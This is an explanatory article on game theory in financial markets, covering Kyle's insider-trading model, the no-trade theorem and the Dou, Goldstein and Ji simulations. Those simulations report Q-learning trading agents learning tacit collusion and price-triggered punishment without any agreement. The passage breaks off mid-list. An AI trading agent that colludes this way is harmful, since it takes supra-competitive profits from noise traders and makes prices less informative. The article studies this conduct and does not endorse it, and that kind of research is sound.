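# Game-theoretic models of financial markets and what they mean for trading agents that learn

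## What makes a financial market a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists apply it to financial markets because investors affect one another through prices. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down for whoever trades next, so each investor's best order depends on the orders that others are about to send, which the investor has to guess.

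The classical models assume that traders reason this problem through to the end. Many traders today are programs, and some of these are learning agents, which adjust how they choose trades based on the results. To test whether the classical predictions still hold for learning agents, researchers mostly run simulations in which a learning agent replaces the reasoning trader in a classical model. Dou, Goldstein and Ji did this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* with speculators who hold private information, and their learning agents came to collude without any agreement. The classical theory, which starts with the mechanics of a trade, shows why this result is odd.

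### How a trade happens

On most exchanges traders send two kinds of order. A limit order sets a price, such as "sell at $100.02 or more", and waits in a list called the limit order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once at the best price waiting in the book. The bid is the highest price that anyone in the book will pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the bid–ask spread is the gap between them. With a bid of $99.98 and an ask of $100.02, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses four cents to whoever posted the two quotes.

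Large orders cost more than that. Suppose 200 shares are offered at $100.02 and the next 300 at $100.05. A trader who places a market order for 500 buys both lots, pays just under $100.04 a share on average, and leaves a higher ask. Price impact is how far a trade moves the price against the trader who makes it. Part of the movement may last, because other traders see the order and wonder what the buyer knows.

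### Who takes part

An informed trader knows something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. Suppose a share is worth $112 but trades at $100. Suppose also that each share of order flow (purchases minus sales in a period) adds ten cents to the price, a linear rule of the kind in Albert Kyle's 1985 model, and that everyone pays the resulting price. A lone informed trader does best by buying 60 shares, which raises the price to $106 and earns a profit of $360. If a rival with the same information also buys 60, the price rises to $112 and both earn nothing. Each trader therefore needs a view of what the other will do to choose a sensible quantity.

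A market maker is a firm that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, so that others can trade at once. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). A market maker earns the spread between its two prices and loses money to traders who know more than it does, which economists call adverse selection. Its best quote therefore depends on how many of its customers hold private information and on its competitors' quotes. In Han's (2022) model, from *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, wider spreads bring more profit per trade but fewer trades, and a firm that undercuts the others takes their orders.

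Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, as when a household sells shares to pay for a house. Models usually give them no decision to make. Dou and colleagues (2025), for example, draw their order flow at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Noise traders' costs still depend on the other participants, because market makers account for informed traders when they set the spread.

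Large funds may have no private information, but they trade in such size that price impact becomes their main expense. A fund with a million shares to sell will spread the sale over hours or days. Anyone who spots the pattern can sell first and buy back more cheaply later, so the fund's best schedule depends on who is watching and how they are likely to respond.

### Why anyone trades at all

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) open *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, and ask whether the trader should speculate on it. They show that under certain conditions the report creates no opportunity to trade, a result now known as the no-trade theorem.

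The result assumes that traders have already exchanged everything worth exchanging, so nobody needs cash or insurance. They dislike risk, and they agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they started from different opinions. It is also common knowledge that any trade that takes place is acceptable to everyone in it: each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. When private information then arrives, the only reason left to trade is the hope of winning a bet. Since one side's win is the other's loss, the other side's willingness to bet is bad news about the bet. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

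Milgrom and Stokey give a small example, retold here with names and a harvest. Ben pays Anna a dollar if the harvest is good, and Anna pays Ben a dollar if it is poor. There are five possible crop reports. Anna can recognise report 5 and Ben can recognise report 1, but each can only narrow any other report down to two possibilities.

| Report | Chance of this report and a good harvest | Chance of this report and a poor harvest | What Anna can tell | What Ben can tell |
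|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the report is number 3. Anna can tell that it is 3 or 4, and across those two rows a good harvest is twice as likely as a poor one. Ben can tell that it is 2 or 3, and in his two rows a poor harvest is twice as likely as a good one. Each expects to win with probability two-thirds, so if they reason no further, they make the bet.

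Suppose each trader now considers when the other would accept. Ben would refuse on seeing report 1, because a good harvest is then four times as likely as a poor one. So if Anna sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the report must be 2, which is bad for Anna, and she should refuse. The same argument, starting from the other end of the table, shows that Ben should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". When the report is 3, Anna sees "3 or 4" and knows that Ben would have refused at 4. His acceptance therefore means that the report is 3, where the odds are exactly even. Her chance is now one-half instead of two-thirds, and a trader even slightly averse to risk turns the bet down.

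Prices can still move in such a market. Milgrom and Stokey show that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades but the change in prices reveals everyone's private information. They also ask why anyone would pay to gather information that cannot earn a profit.

The usual solution is to add noise traders. They break the first condition because they have a reason to trade other than a bet, and their presence means that an order may not reflect private information. Suppose a share is worth $110 or $90 with equal probability, and a competitive market maker does not know which. If every customer is informed, every buyer knows that the share is worth $110, so the market maker must ask $110 and the buyer gains nothing. Now suppose three in four customers are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the share is worth. A purchase then raises the probability of the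 higher value only to 62.5%, so the market maker can ask $102.50 and break even. An informed buyer makes $7.50 a share, funded by three noise traders who lose an average of $2.50 each.

The assumption is convenient but slightly awkward, because the model needs a group of people who lose money on average and keep trading. Their need for cash makes this less strange, since they are paying to trade immediately.

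Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, look for another way out in limits on computing power. In their model, each player commits to a pattern of moves that repeats forever, and a longer pattern represents more computing power. Players can always reach a stable outcome if their pattern lengths differ slightly, but in some games they cannot if the lengths are identical. In a matching game, for example, a player whose pattern is the same length as its opponent's can line the two up and win every round, so the loser wants to change. Li and Deng count this endless readjustment as "trade", although no asset changes hands. Their theorem is therefore much more relevant to whether programs settle down than to why people buy and sell.

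### Equilibrium, in one round and in many

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Return to the two informed traders and the share worth $112. One trader's profit, in dollars, depends on both quantities:

| | Rival buys 30 | Rival buys 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 30 | 180 | 150 |
| Buy 40 | 200 | 160 |
| Buy 45 | 202.50 | 157.50 |

If the rival buys 40, the best reply is also 40, so the Nash equilibrium is for each trader to buy 40 and earn $160. Each would earn $180 if both bought 30. But the best reply to a rival who buys 30 is 45, so in a single round each trader would gain by breaking an agreement to buy 30.

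Markets open day after day, however, so traders can play a repeated game, which is the same game played round after round by players who can react to earlier rounds. Market makers who post new quotes every period are in a repeated game, and so are two informed traders who meet over a new asset each day. Repetition allows a trigger strategy, in which players cooperate until a sign of cheating appears and then compete hard for a time as punishment. Here each trader would buy 30 until the price showed extra buying, and then 40 for the next two rounds. Cheating gains $22.50 once and costs $20 in each round of punishment, so it is unprofitable for anyone who values a dollar next round at 68 cents or more today. The $20 is a supra-competitive profit, meaning profit above what players earn in the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

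The scheme depends on the traders being able to spot cheating. If both buy 30 shares, the price should be $106. A price of $107.50 might mean that the rival bought 45, or that a household bought 15 for its own reasons.

Traders can also end up buying 30 shares each without any threat. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what never happens. Suppose a trader once bought 45 shares in a round when noise traders happened to buy 60. The price overshot to $113.50, the trader lost $67.50, and it concluded that large orders lose money. It now buys 30 every time. Its forecast for 30 is accurate, but it never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake about large orders. Dou and colleagues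 use a closely related idea, in which speculators persistently undervalue aggressive trading.

Actions are strategic complements when each player finds them more attractive as more of the others take them. Withdrawals from an investment fund are an example if each one forces the fund to sell assets cheaply, because that leaves less for the investors who stay and gives them more reason to leave. The two informed traders are in the opposite position, since the more one buys, the less the other wants to buy.

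### Learning by trial and error

None of the reasoning above happens inside the simplest learning agents. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it after each result. Picture a table with a row for every situation s and a column for every action x. The entry Q(s,x) estimates the total profit from taking action x in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each round the agent changes a single entry:

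Q(s,x) ← (1−α)Q(s,x) + α[profit + ρ·max Q(s′,x′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′,x′) is the largest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor ρ is the value today of a dollar received next round. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest result gets relative to all earlier ones.

Suppose the action is "buy 40", its current entry is 3,000, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. The agent buys 40 shares and earns $160, and the best entry in the next situation is 3,200. The bracket comes to 160 + 0.95 × 3,200 = 3,200, so the new entry is 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 3,200 = 3,020, a tenth of the way from 3,000 to 3,200. Earning $160 a round for ever is also worth $3,200 at that discount factor.

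With a high learning rate, a short run of bad luck can shift the estimate sharply because older results lose weight quickly. At α = 0.1, a result from twenty updates ago has about an eighth of the weight of the newest one. At α = 0.01, it has more than four-fifths, but learning takes far longer.

An agent that always picked the largest entry in the row might never discover that another action was better. It therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions that do not look best to learn their value. Usually, the agent chooses at random with some small probability, which shrinks over time, and otherwise takes the best-looking action. In the baseline experiments of Dou and colleagues, agents try each action about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone, which is rarely practical outside a simulator.

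For one agent on its own there is a proof that all this works. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, showed that the table converges to the true values with probability one if three things hold:

- The average reward and the odds of each next situation depend only on the current situation and action, by laws that never change.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
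- The learning rates shrink, but slowly: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies; a constant rate does not.

### When the surroundings learn too

When a second learning agent enters the market, the laws the first agent faces are no longer fixed. The first agent might buy 45 shares in a situation that looks the same as last week's. It earns $202.50 if the rival buys 30 shares, but only $67.50 if the rival has since switched to buying 60. Both results go into the same entry of the table, so the entry averages profits earned against strategies the rival no longer uses. As the agent adjusts, the rival's results change, and the rival adjusts in turn. Computer scientists call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a review of learning with many agents, illustrates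 it with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it may not remain so once the opponent starts to learn.

Exploration makes learning harder because each agent's random experiments add noise to the others' results. An agent also cannot easily tell whether its profit rose because it traded better or because a rival changed its strategy.

So the usual guarantees fail. Han notes that multi-agent Q-learning for market makers has no general convergence guarantee, and that researchers check for convergence only after the fact. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists exceptions for games with a special structure, including two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy.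 Dou and colleagues report that no general result exists for a repeated market with several speculators, an adapting market maker and random noise trading.

Even without the guarantee, learners that ignore one another often do well in practice when they are alike and get frequent feedback, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Many simulated markets do settle, but nobody can tell from theory where. Two agents might settle at the Nash equilibrium of 40 shares each, at 30 each sustained by a punishment scheme, or at 30 each because both hold the same mistaken belief about large orders. The last two can look identical from the outside until someone changes the amount of noise or forces an agent to deviate.

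### Traders built on language models

A language-model trader gets its skill from an enormous body of text, which may well include accounts of bubbles, spreads and game theory, rather than from trading in the market at hand. Li and Deng point out that its weights (the internal numbers that training sets) stay fixed while it trades. The systems that *Agentic Trading* (2026) surveys adapt instead by storing their experiences, reflecting on results and drawing on that memory before the next decision. A Q-learner starts with an arbitrary table and needs a million rounds to learn, but a language model can place a plausible order in its first. The drawback is that its habits come from outside the market. Researchers suspect that training on human writing passes on human biases, and *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately uses such models to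 imitate investors' aversion to losses. The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Ouyang and a co-author changed the size of simulated price bubbles by changing the prompt.

Knowing about markets does not guarantee competent trading in one. In 1993 Gode and Sunder ran double auctions, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks, with programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the available gains as people do. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human subjects in double auctions with language models, and prices approached equilibrium more slowly than with people or never reached it. The models' behavior also differed considerably between model families and between buying and selling, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about another.

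## Kyle's model of trading on private information

The example of the share worth $112 assumed that each share of order flow adds ten cents to the price. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, showed how such a number can be derived. In his model, the market maker decides how strongly the price responds to orders, an informed trader decides how strongly to trade on private information, and each decision is the best one given the other. Dou and colleagues built their experiments on this model, so its predictions are the benchmark for their learning agents.

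### One informed trader, one round

An asset will turn out to be worth v. Only the informed trader knows v, but everyone knows that it comes from a normal distribution with mean v̄ and standard deviation σv. The informed trader orders x shares, and noise traders together order u shares, with negative numbers meaning sales. u is independent of v and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σu. The informed trader chooses x without seeing u. The market maker sees only the total order flow, y = x + u, and then sets one price at which it fills every order.

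Kyle assumes that this price equals the expected value of the asset given the order flow, so the market maker breaks even on average. Two market makers competing for the order flow would produce this result if they undercut each other until neither made a profit, but market makers that learn by trial and error may not reach that point.

Start with the informed trader. Suppose the price follows a straight line, p = v̄ + λy, where λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. Noise orders average zero, so a trader who orders x expects to pay v̄ + λx and to earn

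(v − v̄ − λx)·x

The bracket is the profit per share, which shrinks as the order grows. An order of (v − v̄)/λ would push the expected price to v and earn nothing. Profit peaks at half that size, x = (v − v̄)/(2λ). Beyond this point, one more share would still make money by itself, but it would also raise the price of every other share in the order, which costs more than the extra share earns. Writing the order as x = β(v − v̄) gives β = 1/(2λ).

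Now take the market maker's side. The order flow is β(v − v̄) + u, which is a noisy measurement of v. With normal distributions, the best estimate of v from such a measurement is again a straight line, and its slope is

λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

The numerator is the covariance of the order flow with the asset's value, and the denominator is the variance of the order flow. In equilibrium both conditions hold at once. Putting λ = 1/(2β) into the second one gives β²σv² = σu², and therefore

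β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu)

The ten-cent rule follows when σv is $12 and σu is 60 shares. β is then five shares per dollar, so a trader who knows that a $100 share is worth $112 buys 60 shares, as before.

The condition β²σv² = σu² means that the informed trader's orders have the same variance as the noise traders' orders. Half the variance of the order flow therefore comes from information and half from noise, so observing the order flow, or the price set from it, removes half the variance of v.

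If noise trading doubles, λ halves, the informed trader doubles every order, and the price stays exactly as informative as it was. Kyle points out that this result requires the informed trader to be indifferent to risk. The informed trader's average profit, σvσu/2, also doubles, and all of it comes from the noise traders.

Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are straight lines. Whether a pair of curved rules could also form an equilibrium remained open for four decades, until Monteiro and Tourky (2026) ruled it out in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*. They show that noise traders can never lose more than σvσu/2 on average, whatever strategy the informed trader follows, as long as the market maker prices the order flow correctly. They then show that every equilibrium reaches this limit and that only a straight-line strategy can. Researchers routinely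 estimate λ from market data to measure price impact, and a second equilibrium would have made those estimates ambiguous. The proof depends on the normal distribution. Monteiro and Tourky cite a version by Cho and El Karoui in which the asset can take only two values and the equilibrium price rule bends sharply.

### Several traders with the same information

Now let N traders know v. If each of the others orders β(v − v̄), their orders together close a fraction λ(N − 1)β of the gap between v̄ and v. The remaining trader's best order closes half of what is left. All N traders are in the same position, so they all order the same amount, which requires β = 1/((N+1)λ). The market maker's formula is the one above with Nβ in place of β. Solving the two together gives

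β = σu/(σv√N) and λ = (σv/σu)·√N/(N+1)

The traders' combined orders now have N times the variance of the noise, so a fraction 1/(N+1) of the uncertainty about v remains after trading. Each trader orders less than a lone trader would, but together they order more, because a trader who holds back gives up the extra shares alone while keeping the price down for everyone.

The traders could avoid this by forming a cartel. Its members would together trade as the single informed trader does in Kyle's model, and split the profit. The table sets σv = σu = 1, so profits are in units of σvσu.

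| | One trader | Two competing | Cartel of two | Ten competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trader's order per dollar of v − v̄ | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| Price impact λ | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.5 | 0.287 |
| Average profit of each trader | 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.25 | 0.029 |
| Noise traders' average loss | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.5 | 0.287 |
| Share of uncertainty left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

A cartel of two informed traders costs noise traders only about 6% more than competition between them does. It has a larger effect on price informativeness, leaving half the uncertainty about the asset's value instead of a third. Both effects are severe with ten traders.

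The cartel of two does not hold together for a single round, because either member can earn more by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Suppose the market maker expects the cartel and sets λ = 0.5. If one member trades the agreed 0.5 shares per dollar, the other's best reply is 0.75. The cheater then earns about 0.281 on average instead of 0.25, and the loyal partner earns about 0.188. The market maker also earns about 0.031, because it overestimates how much each share of order flow reveals.

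The partner faces the same temptation. If the market maker keeps λ at 0.5, the two traders settle at 0.667 shares per dollar and earn 0.222 each. A market maker that notices the heavier trading will lower λ to 0.471, because an order of a given size now signals smaller news. The traders then trade the competitive 0.707 shares per dollar and earn 0.236 each. Both would earn more in the cartel, but neither has a reason to stay in it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

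Cheating is also hard to see in the price. When the asset is worth one standard deviation more than expected, cheating raises the price by 0.125 on average, while noise trading alone gives the price a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Many rounds of trading

Kyle's dynamic model has a series of auctions over one trading day. The market maker remembers the order flow, so buying in one auction raises the price in that auction and in later ones. A large order therefore costs the informed trader more than it would if there were only one auction. In each auction, the trader weighs the profit available now against the information that the order reveals.

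The effect already appears with two auctions. If σv = 1 and the same total amount of noise trading is split evenly between them, the trader in Kyle's model removes about 31% of the uncertainty in the first auction, compared with half if there were only one. In the second, the trader has no later auction to save information for and removes half of the remaining uncertainty, which leaves about 35% of the original. The trader's average profit is 0.62, up from 0.5 with a single auction.

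As the auctions come closer together, the profit approaches σvσu, double the one-round figure. The uncertainty falls at a steady rate all day and reaches zero at the close. Price impact, λ, also stays constant. Kyle argues that it can neither fall nor rise in equilibrium. If λ were going to fall in the afternoon, the trader could buy in the morning, driving the price up steeply, then sell in the afternoon at a higher average price, because each sale would move the price less. The trader could do this in any quantity, so the profit would be unlimited. If λ were going to rise, the trader would use up all the information before the rise.

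In this limit, the informed trader accounts for a small share of the volume but determines the closing price, because the informed orders keep pushing the price in the same direction while noise orders tend to cancel out.

The trader does not gain by adding random orders as a disguise because, given λ, they only move the trade away from its most profitable size, as Vives (2009) explains in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*. Vives also describes a version by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the trader must publish each trade before the next round, much as American company insiders have to report theirs. An undisguised first trade would then reveal v completely, so in equilibrium the trader adds random orders in every round except the last. Prices still become informative sooner than they would without disclosure.

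An informed trader can be patient only if no one else has the same information. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, put several traders with the same information into the many-round market and found that their trades reveal most of it very rapidly. If one trader waits, the others move the price first. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, the price reflects the information immediately and λ falls to zero. According to Vives, these traders trade even faster if they are risk-averse, because trading early avoids uncertainty about later prices.

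Adding informed traders makes prices reflect information faster only if the traders all know the same thing. *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) studies traders who each have a different noisy estimate of the asset's value. These traders can learn from one another through the order flow, and each learns faster than the market maker because it knows its own estimate and can subtract its own order. An aggressive order therefore reveals more to rivals than to the market maker, so the traders play a waiting game in which each tries to let the others reveal their information first.

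Late in the day the traders can trade in opposite directions, because by then the market maker has a good idea of their average estimate. If the average is about $106 and one of two traders has an estimate of $109, the other's must be near $103, so the first wants to buy and the other wants to sell.

Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous version and found that after some point, prices would have been more informative with a single informed trader than with several. So much private information remains near the close that the market approaches complete illiquidity, where even a small order would move the price enormously. The number of informed traders is therefore a poor guide to how informative a price is. Two programs that buy the same data feed resemble the case in Holden and Subrahmanyam, while two that rely on different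 sources may well play the waiting game.

### Who pays for the information

So far the informed traders have received their information for free. Milgrom and Stokey asked why anyone would pay for information that earns nothing. Two years earlier, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) had shown in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that this question leads to a paradox. If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, a trader who paid for research would know no more than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody pays, the price reflects no research, and the first trader to do some will profit from it. Neither situation is stable, so a market without noise has no equilibrium.

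Their way out is a price that reveals only part of what the informed traders know. In their model, a large number of small traders can each pay a cost c to observe one component of an asset's return. Random variation in the supply of the asset blurs the price. Traders keep buying the information until those who have it are no better off, after paying for it, than those who do not. At that point, as long as some traders pay and others do not, the squared correlation between the price and the information is

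1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the component that research can reveal divided by the variance of the part that nobody can predict. With ac = 0.05 and n = 1, the result is about 0.89. Cheaper or better information makes the price more revealing. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because extra noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and their trading makes the price as revealing as it was before.

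The result changes when traders in Kyle's market have to pay for their information. More noise trading then raises the profits from being informed, so more traders pay for research and the price becomes more informative. With σv = σu = 1 and a research cost of 0.05, six competing traders earn 0.058 each before that cost, and a seventh trader would reduce this to 0.047. Six traders therefore pay, and one-seventh of the uncertainty about the asset's value remains. If σu doubles, eleven traders pay and only one-twelfth remains.

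Collusion could in principle finance research too, since it raises the reward for being informed, but the two-trader case suggests that the public gets little in return. If research costs 0.24, two traders who expect to compete will not both pay for it, because each would earn only 0.236 from trading. One pays, and half the uncertainty remains. Two traders who can count on a cartel both pay and earn 0.25 each, but half the uncertainty still remains, because the second trader has bought the same research and adds no information to the price.

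Traders rarely learn the exact value v from their research. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) lets the informed trader choose what to find out as well as how to trade. The trader's best estimate of v then replaces v in the model, and the market maker learns about that estimate from the order flow.

### Training on prices that do not react

Kyle's trader limits the size of the order because the order moves the price. A learning agent that trains on a file of past prices can't learn this, because its orders don't change the recorded prices. In the earlier example of a share worth $112, suppose another informed trader bought 60 shares that day, so the recorded price is $106. If the agent tests a purchase of 200 shares against the file, it calculates a profit of $1,200, and a larger order always looks better. In the actual market, those 200 shares would have raised the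 price by $20, to $126, and the agent would have lost $2,800. Its best order would have been 30 shares, for a profit of $90.

Estimating λ and charging the agent for its price impact helps, but λ depends on how much noise trading there is, how many traders are informed and how aggressively they trade, so it can change once a new agent starts trading. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, found that strategies optimised against a fixed price impact do badly when market makers adapt to them.

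Their simulator is a limit order book in which an informed trader, a trader with a large order to fill and several market makers all learn at once. The program freezes the market, shows every agent the same public information and collects the traders' orders before the market makers quote, so that no agent can react to an order it should not have seen yet. In a test modelled on Kyle's market, private information entered the price gradually, as his theory predicts. This supports the model only in part, because it happened only when the researchers restricted the agents to simple strategies. More flexible agents found ways to exploit predictable behaviour, and the market persistently departed from the theory.

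Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, studied the same difficulty in a market where, unlike in Kyle's, nobody has private information. Each agent sees a price and public data about a company, and divides its money between the company's stock and a safe asset. The price then responds to what the agents buy, at a rate the researchers estimated from American investors' holdings between 1982 and 2021. The other investors' behaviour stays fixed, so the agents face their own price impact but no market maker that revises λ. The agents use neural networks instead of a Q-learning table, which lets them choose any portfolio share between zero and one.

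The researchers compared these agents with ideal traders who know exactly how prices form. The agents bought more when the public data pointed to higher returns and invested a smaller share of their money when they had more of it. These adjustments were in the right directions but not the right amounts. A single agent with money worth 1% of the company's market value earned about 3.7% per period, against 4.6% for the ideal trader. When five agents together had money worth 10% of the company's value, they lost about 1.8% per period, while ideal traders would have earned 1.2%. A test on past prices resembles the case of the single small agent, and Gufler and colleagues warn that such a test can make a strategy look much better than it will be among other learners.

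They attribute much of the problem to the noise that each agent's exploration adds to the others' results. But in their own breakdown of the three-point gap in the five-agent case, exploration accounts for only about 1.0 point. Another 2.9 points come from the difficulty of finding a good reply to the other agents even when those agents have stopped experimenting. Weak rivals also leave more profit to collect, which narrows the gap by about 0.9 points. Removing the random exploratory trades would therefore have left most of the gap in place.

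The same five agents also made the market worse at absorbing a temporary increase in the supply of shares than it was without them. An ideal trader knows the price will recover and buys heavily. The agents treated the fall in price as a sign of weaker demand, which had reversed only slowly in their training, and bought too little.

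## Informed traders that learn: the Dou, Goldstein and Ji experiments

Two informed traders in Kyle's market would both earn more by colluding, but each could gain by cheating, and the price reveals little about who traded what. Dou and colleagues replaced these traders with Q-learning agents and let them trade repeatedly. The design comes from research on product pricing. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had Q-learning programs set the prices of competing products. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and when the researchers forced one to cut its price, its rival cut its price too.

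Those sellers could see each other's past prices, and demand never changed at random. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that Q-learning sellers also sustain profits above the competitive level when demand varies and they can see how strong it is. They earn more than sellers facing fixed demand if they put little weight on future profits, and less if they put a lot. Informed traders have a harder problem because they see only a price, which noise traders also move.

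### The simulated market

Each period brings a new asset, such as an option about to expire. As in Kyle's model, its value v and the noise traders' order are normally distributed. Here the value has mean v̄ = 1 and standard deviation 1, and the order has standard deviation σu. Two speculators know v.

Dou and colleagues add a group of investors who ignore news about the asset, such as pension funds hedging a risk or individuals who trade on price patterns. They buy when the price is below v̄ and sell when it is above, and their total demand is z = −ξ(p − v̄), where ξ (xi) measures how strongly they respond to the price. The market maker sees the order flow y from speculators and noise traders, knows how the other investors will respond, and chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

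(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

The first term is the cost of holding whatever nobody else takes, and the second is the cost of setting a price far from the asset's value. The solution is

p = v̄ + [ξy + θ(E[v|y] − v̄)] / (ξ² + θ)

where E[v|y] is the market maker's best estimate of the value given the order flow. If ξ is zero, the price equals that estimate, as in Kyle's model. If ξ is large, the price is close to v̄ + y/ξ, so price impact is about 1/ξ whatever the speculators do. The baseline has ξ = 500 and θ = 0.1, and one unit of order flow therefore moves the price by 0.002. The simulated market maker does not know the formula's inputs and estimates them from the last 10,000 periods.

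Each speculator observes the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. Comparing the previous price with the previous value shows whether the price moved further than usual for that value. The agents have no information about each other's orders or even each other's existence. With ten possible values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, each agent's table has 3,100 rows and 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. The agents choose entirely at random at first, and the probability of a random choice then halves with every 1.4 million or so appearances of a given asset value.

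An experiment consists of 1,000 separate sessions. A session counts as settled only when neither agent's preferred orders have changed for a million periods in a row. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and an experiment could take six hours on 400 processor cores.

### Measuring collusion

Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index that Calvano's group also used:

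Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the speculators earn what they would in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 when they earn as much as a cartel. In the earlier example of a share worth $112, each trader earned $160 by buying 40 shares in the Nash equilibrium and $180 by buying 30 in the cartel. If each buys 35, halfway between the two, each earns $175 and Δ is 0.75.

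With low noise (σu = 0.1), the average index in the experiments was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. These figures are consistent because a cartel of two in this market earns only 12.5% more than two competitors.

The agents could choose only orders from slightly smaller than the cartel's to slightly larger than the competitive one. In the $112 example, that range would be 29 to 41 shares. Two programs that always picked from it at random would have an index of about 0.68, so a high index does not by itself show that the agents learned to collude. The stronger evidence comes from what happened when the researchers interfered with the agents.

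As noise (σu) increases, the index first falls and then rises. It falls because noise makes the price a worse guide to the rival's behaviour, and this mechanism dominates while σu is below about 3. A different mechanism makes the index rise, and it dominates when σu is above about 20. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper on the European Central Bank's website, Goldstein describes collusion as absent in the middle of the range, but according to the original study, profits exceed the competitive level whatever the noise.

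"Low" and "high" noise are relative to this market. By the model's formulas, the combined orders of two colluding speculators have a standard deviation of roughly 270, so the first mechanism dominates only when noise trading is at most about a hundredth the size of informed trading. Even in the main high-noise experiment, where σu = 100, noise trading is about half as large relative to informed trading as it is in Kyle's market with two competing traders.

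### Punishment at low noise

The first mechanism resembles a scheme that Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. Members of a cartel see the market price but not each other's output, so they agree to compete hard for a while whenever the price falls below a threshold. Random changes in demand sometimes set off a price war even though nobody has cheated. The cartel has to accept these price wars, because a threshold too low for random changes to reach would also miss most cheating.

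The earlier plan, in which each trader buys 30 shares until the price shows extra buying, is a trading version of this scheme. Dou and colleagues proved that such a plan can be an equilibrium for fully rational traders only when noise is low and ξ is large. They then tested whether the learning agents had learned something similar.

Once the sessions had settled, the researchers added an extra noise order in a single period, always in the direction that hurt the speculators. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on the agents' next trades. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both agents to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. A weaker reaction followed one period later. Ordinary adjustment would probably have grown with the size of the shock, whereas a price trigger would produce no reaction below a threshold and a similar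 reaction to any shock above it. At σu = 0.1, even the 2.5% shock is more than 25 times the standard deviation of noise trading, so the agents were reacting to prices that a rival could easily cause but noise almost never would.

In another test, the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one period. That agent earned more than usual, and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and both lost profit.

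Dou and colleagues plot the agents' reactions to noise shocks beside those of rational traders using a price trigger, and the two sets of curves look very similar. Some of the similarity arises because they chose the length and probability of punishment and the position of the threshold to match the simulations. The existence of a threshold in the agents' behavior is more persuasive evidence of similarity, because they did not build one into the agents.

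The most direct test removed the previous price from what the agents observe, and the index fell to zero. This also answers the worry about random choice, at least at low noise, because the agents had the same range of orders and ended up at the competitive level. Removing the price also shrinks the table from 3,100 rows to 100, so each entry is updated much more often. Better learning might therefore explain some of the fall, but it would not explain the punishments in the other two tests.

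No agent in these experiments works out that threats deter cheating. Dou and colleagues explain the result through the order in which the table's entries change:

1. While both agents choose at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so their entries rise.
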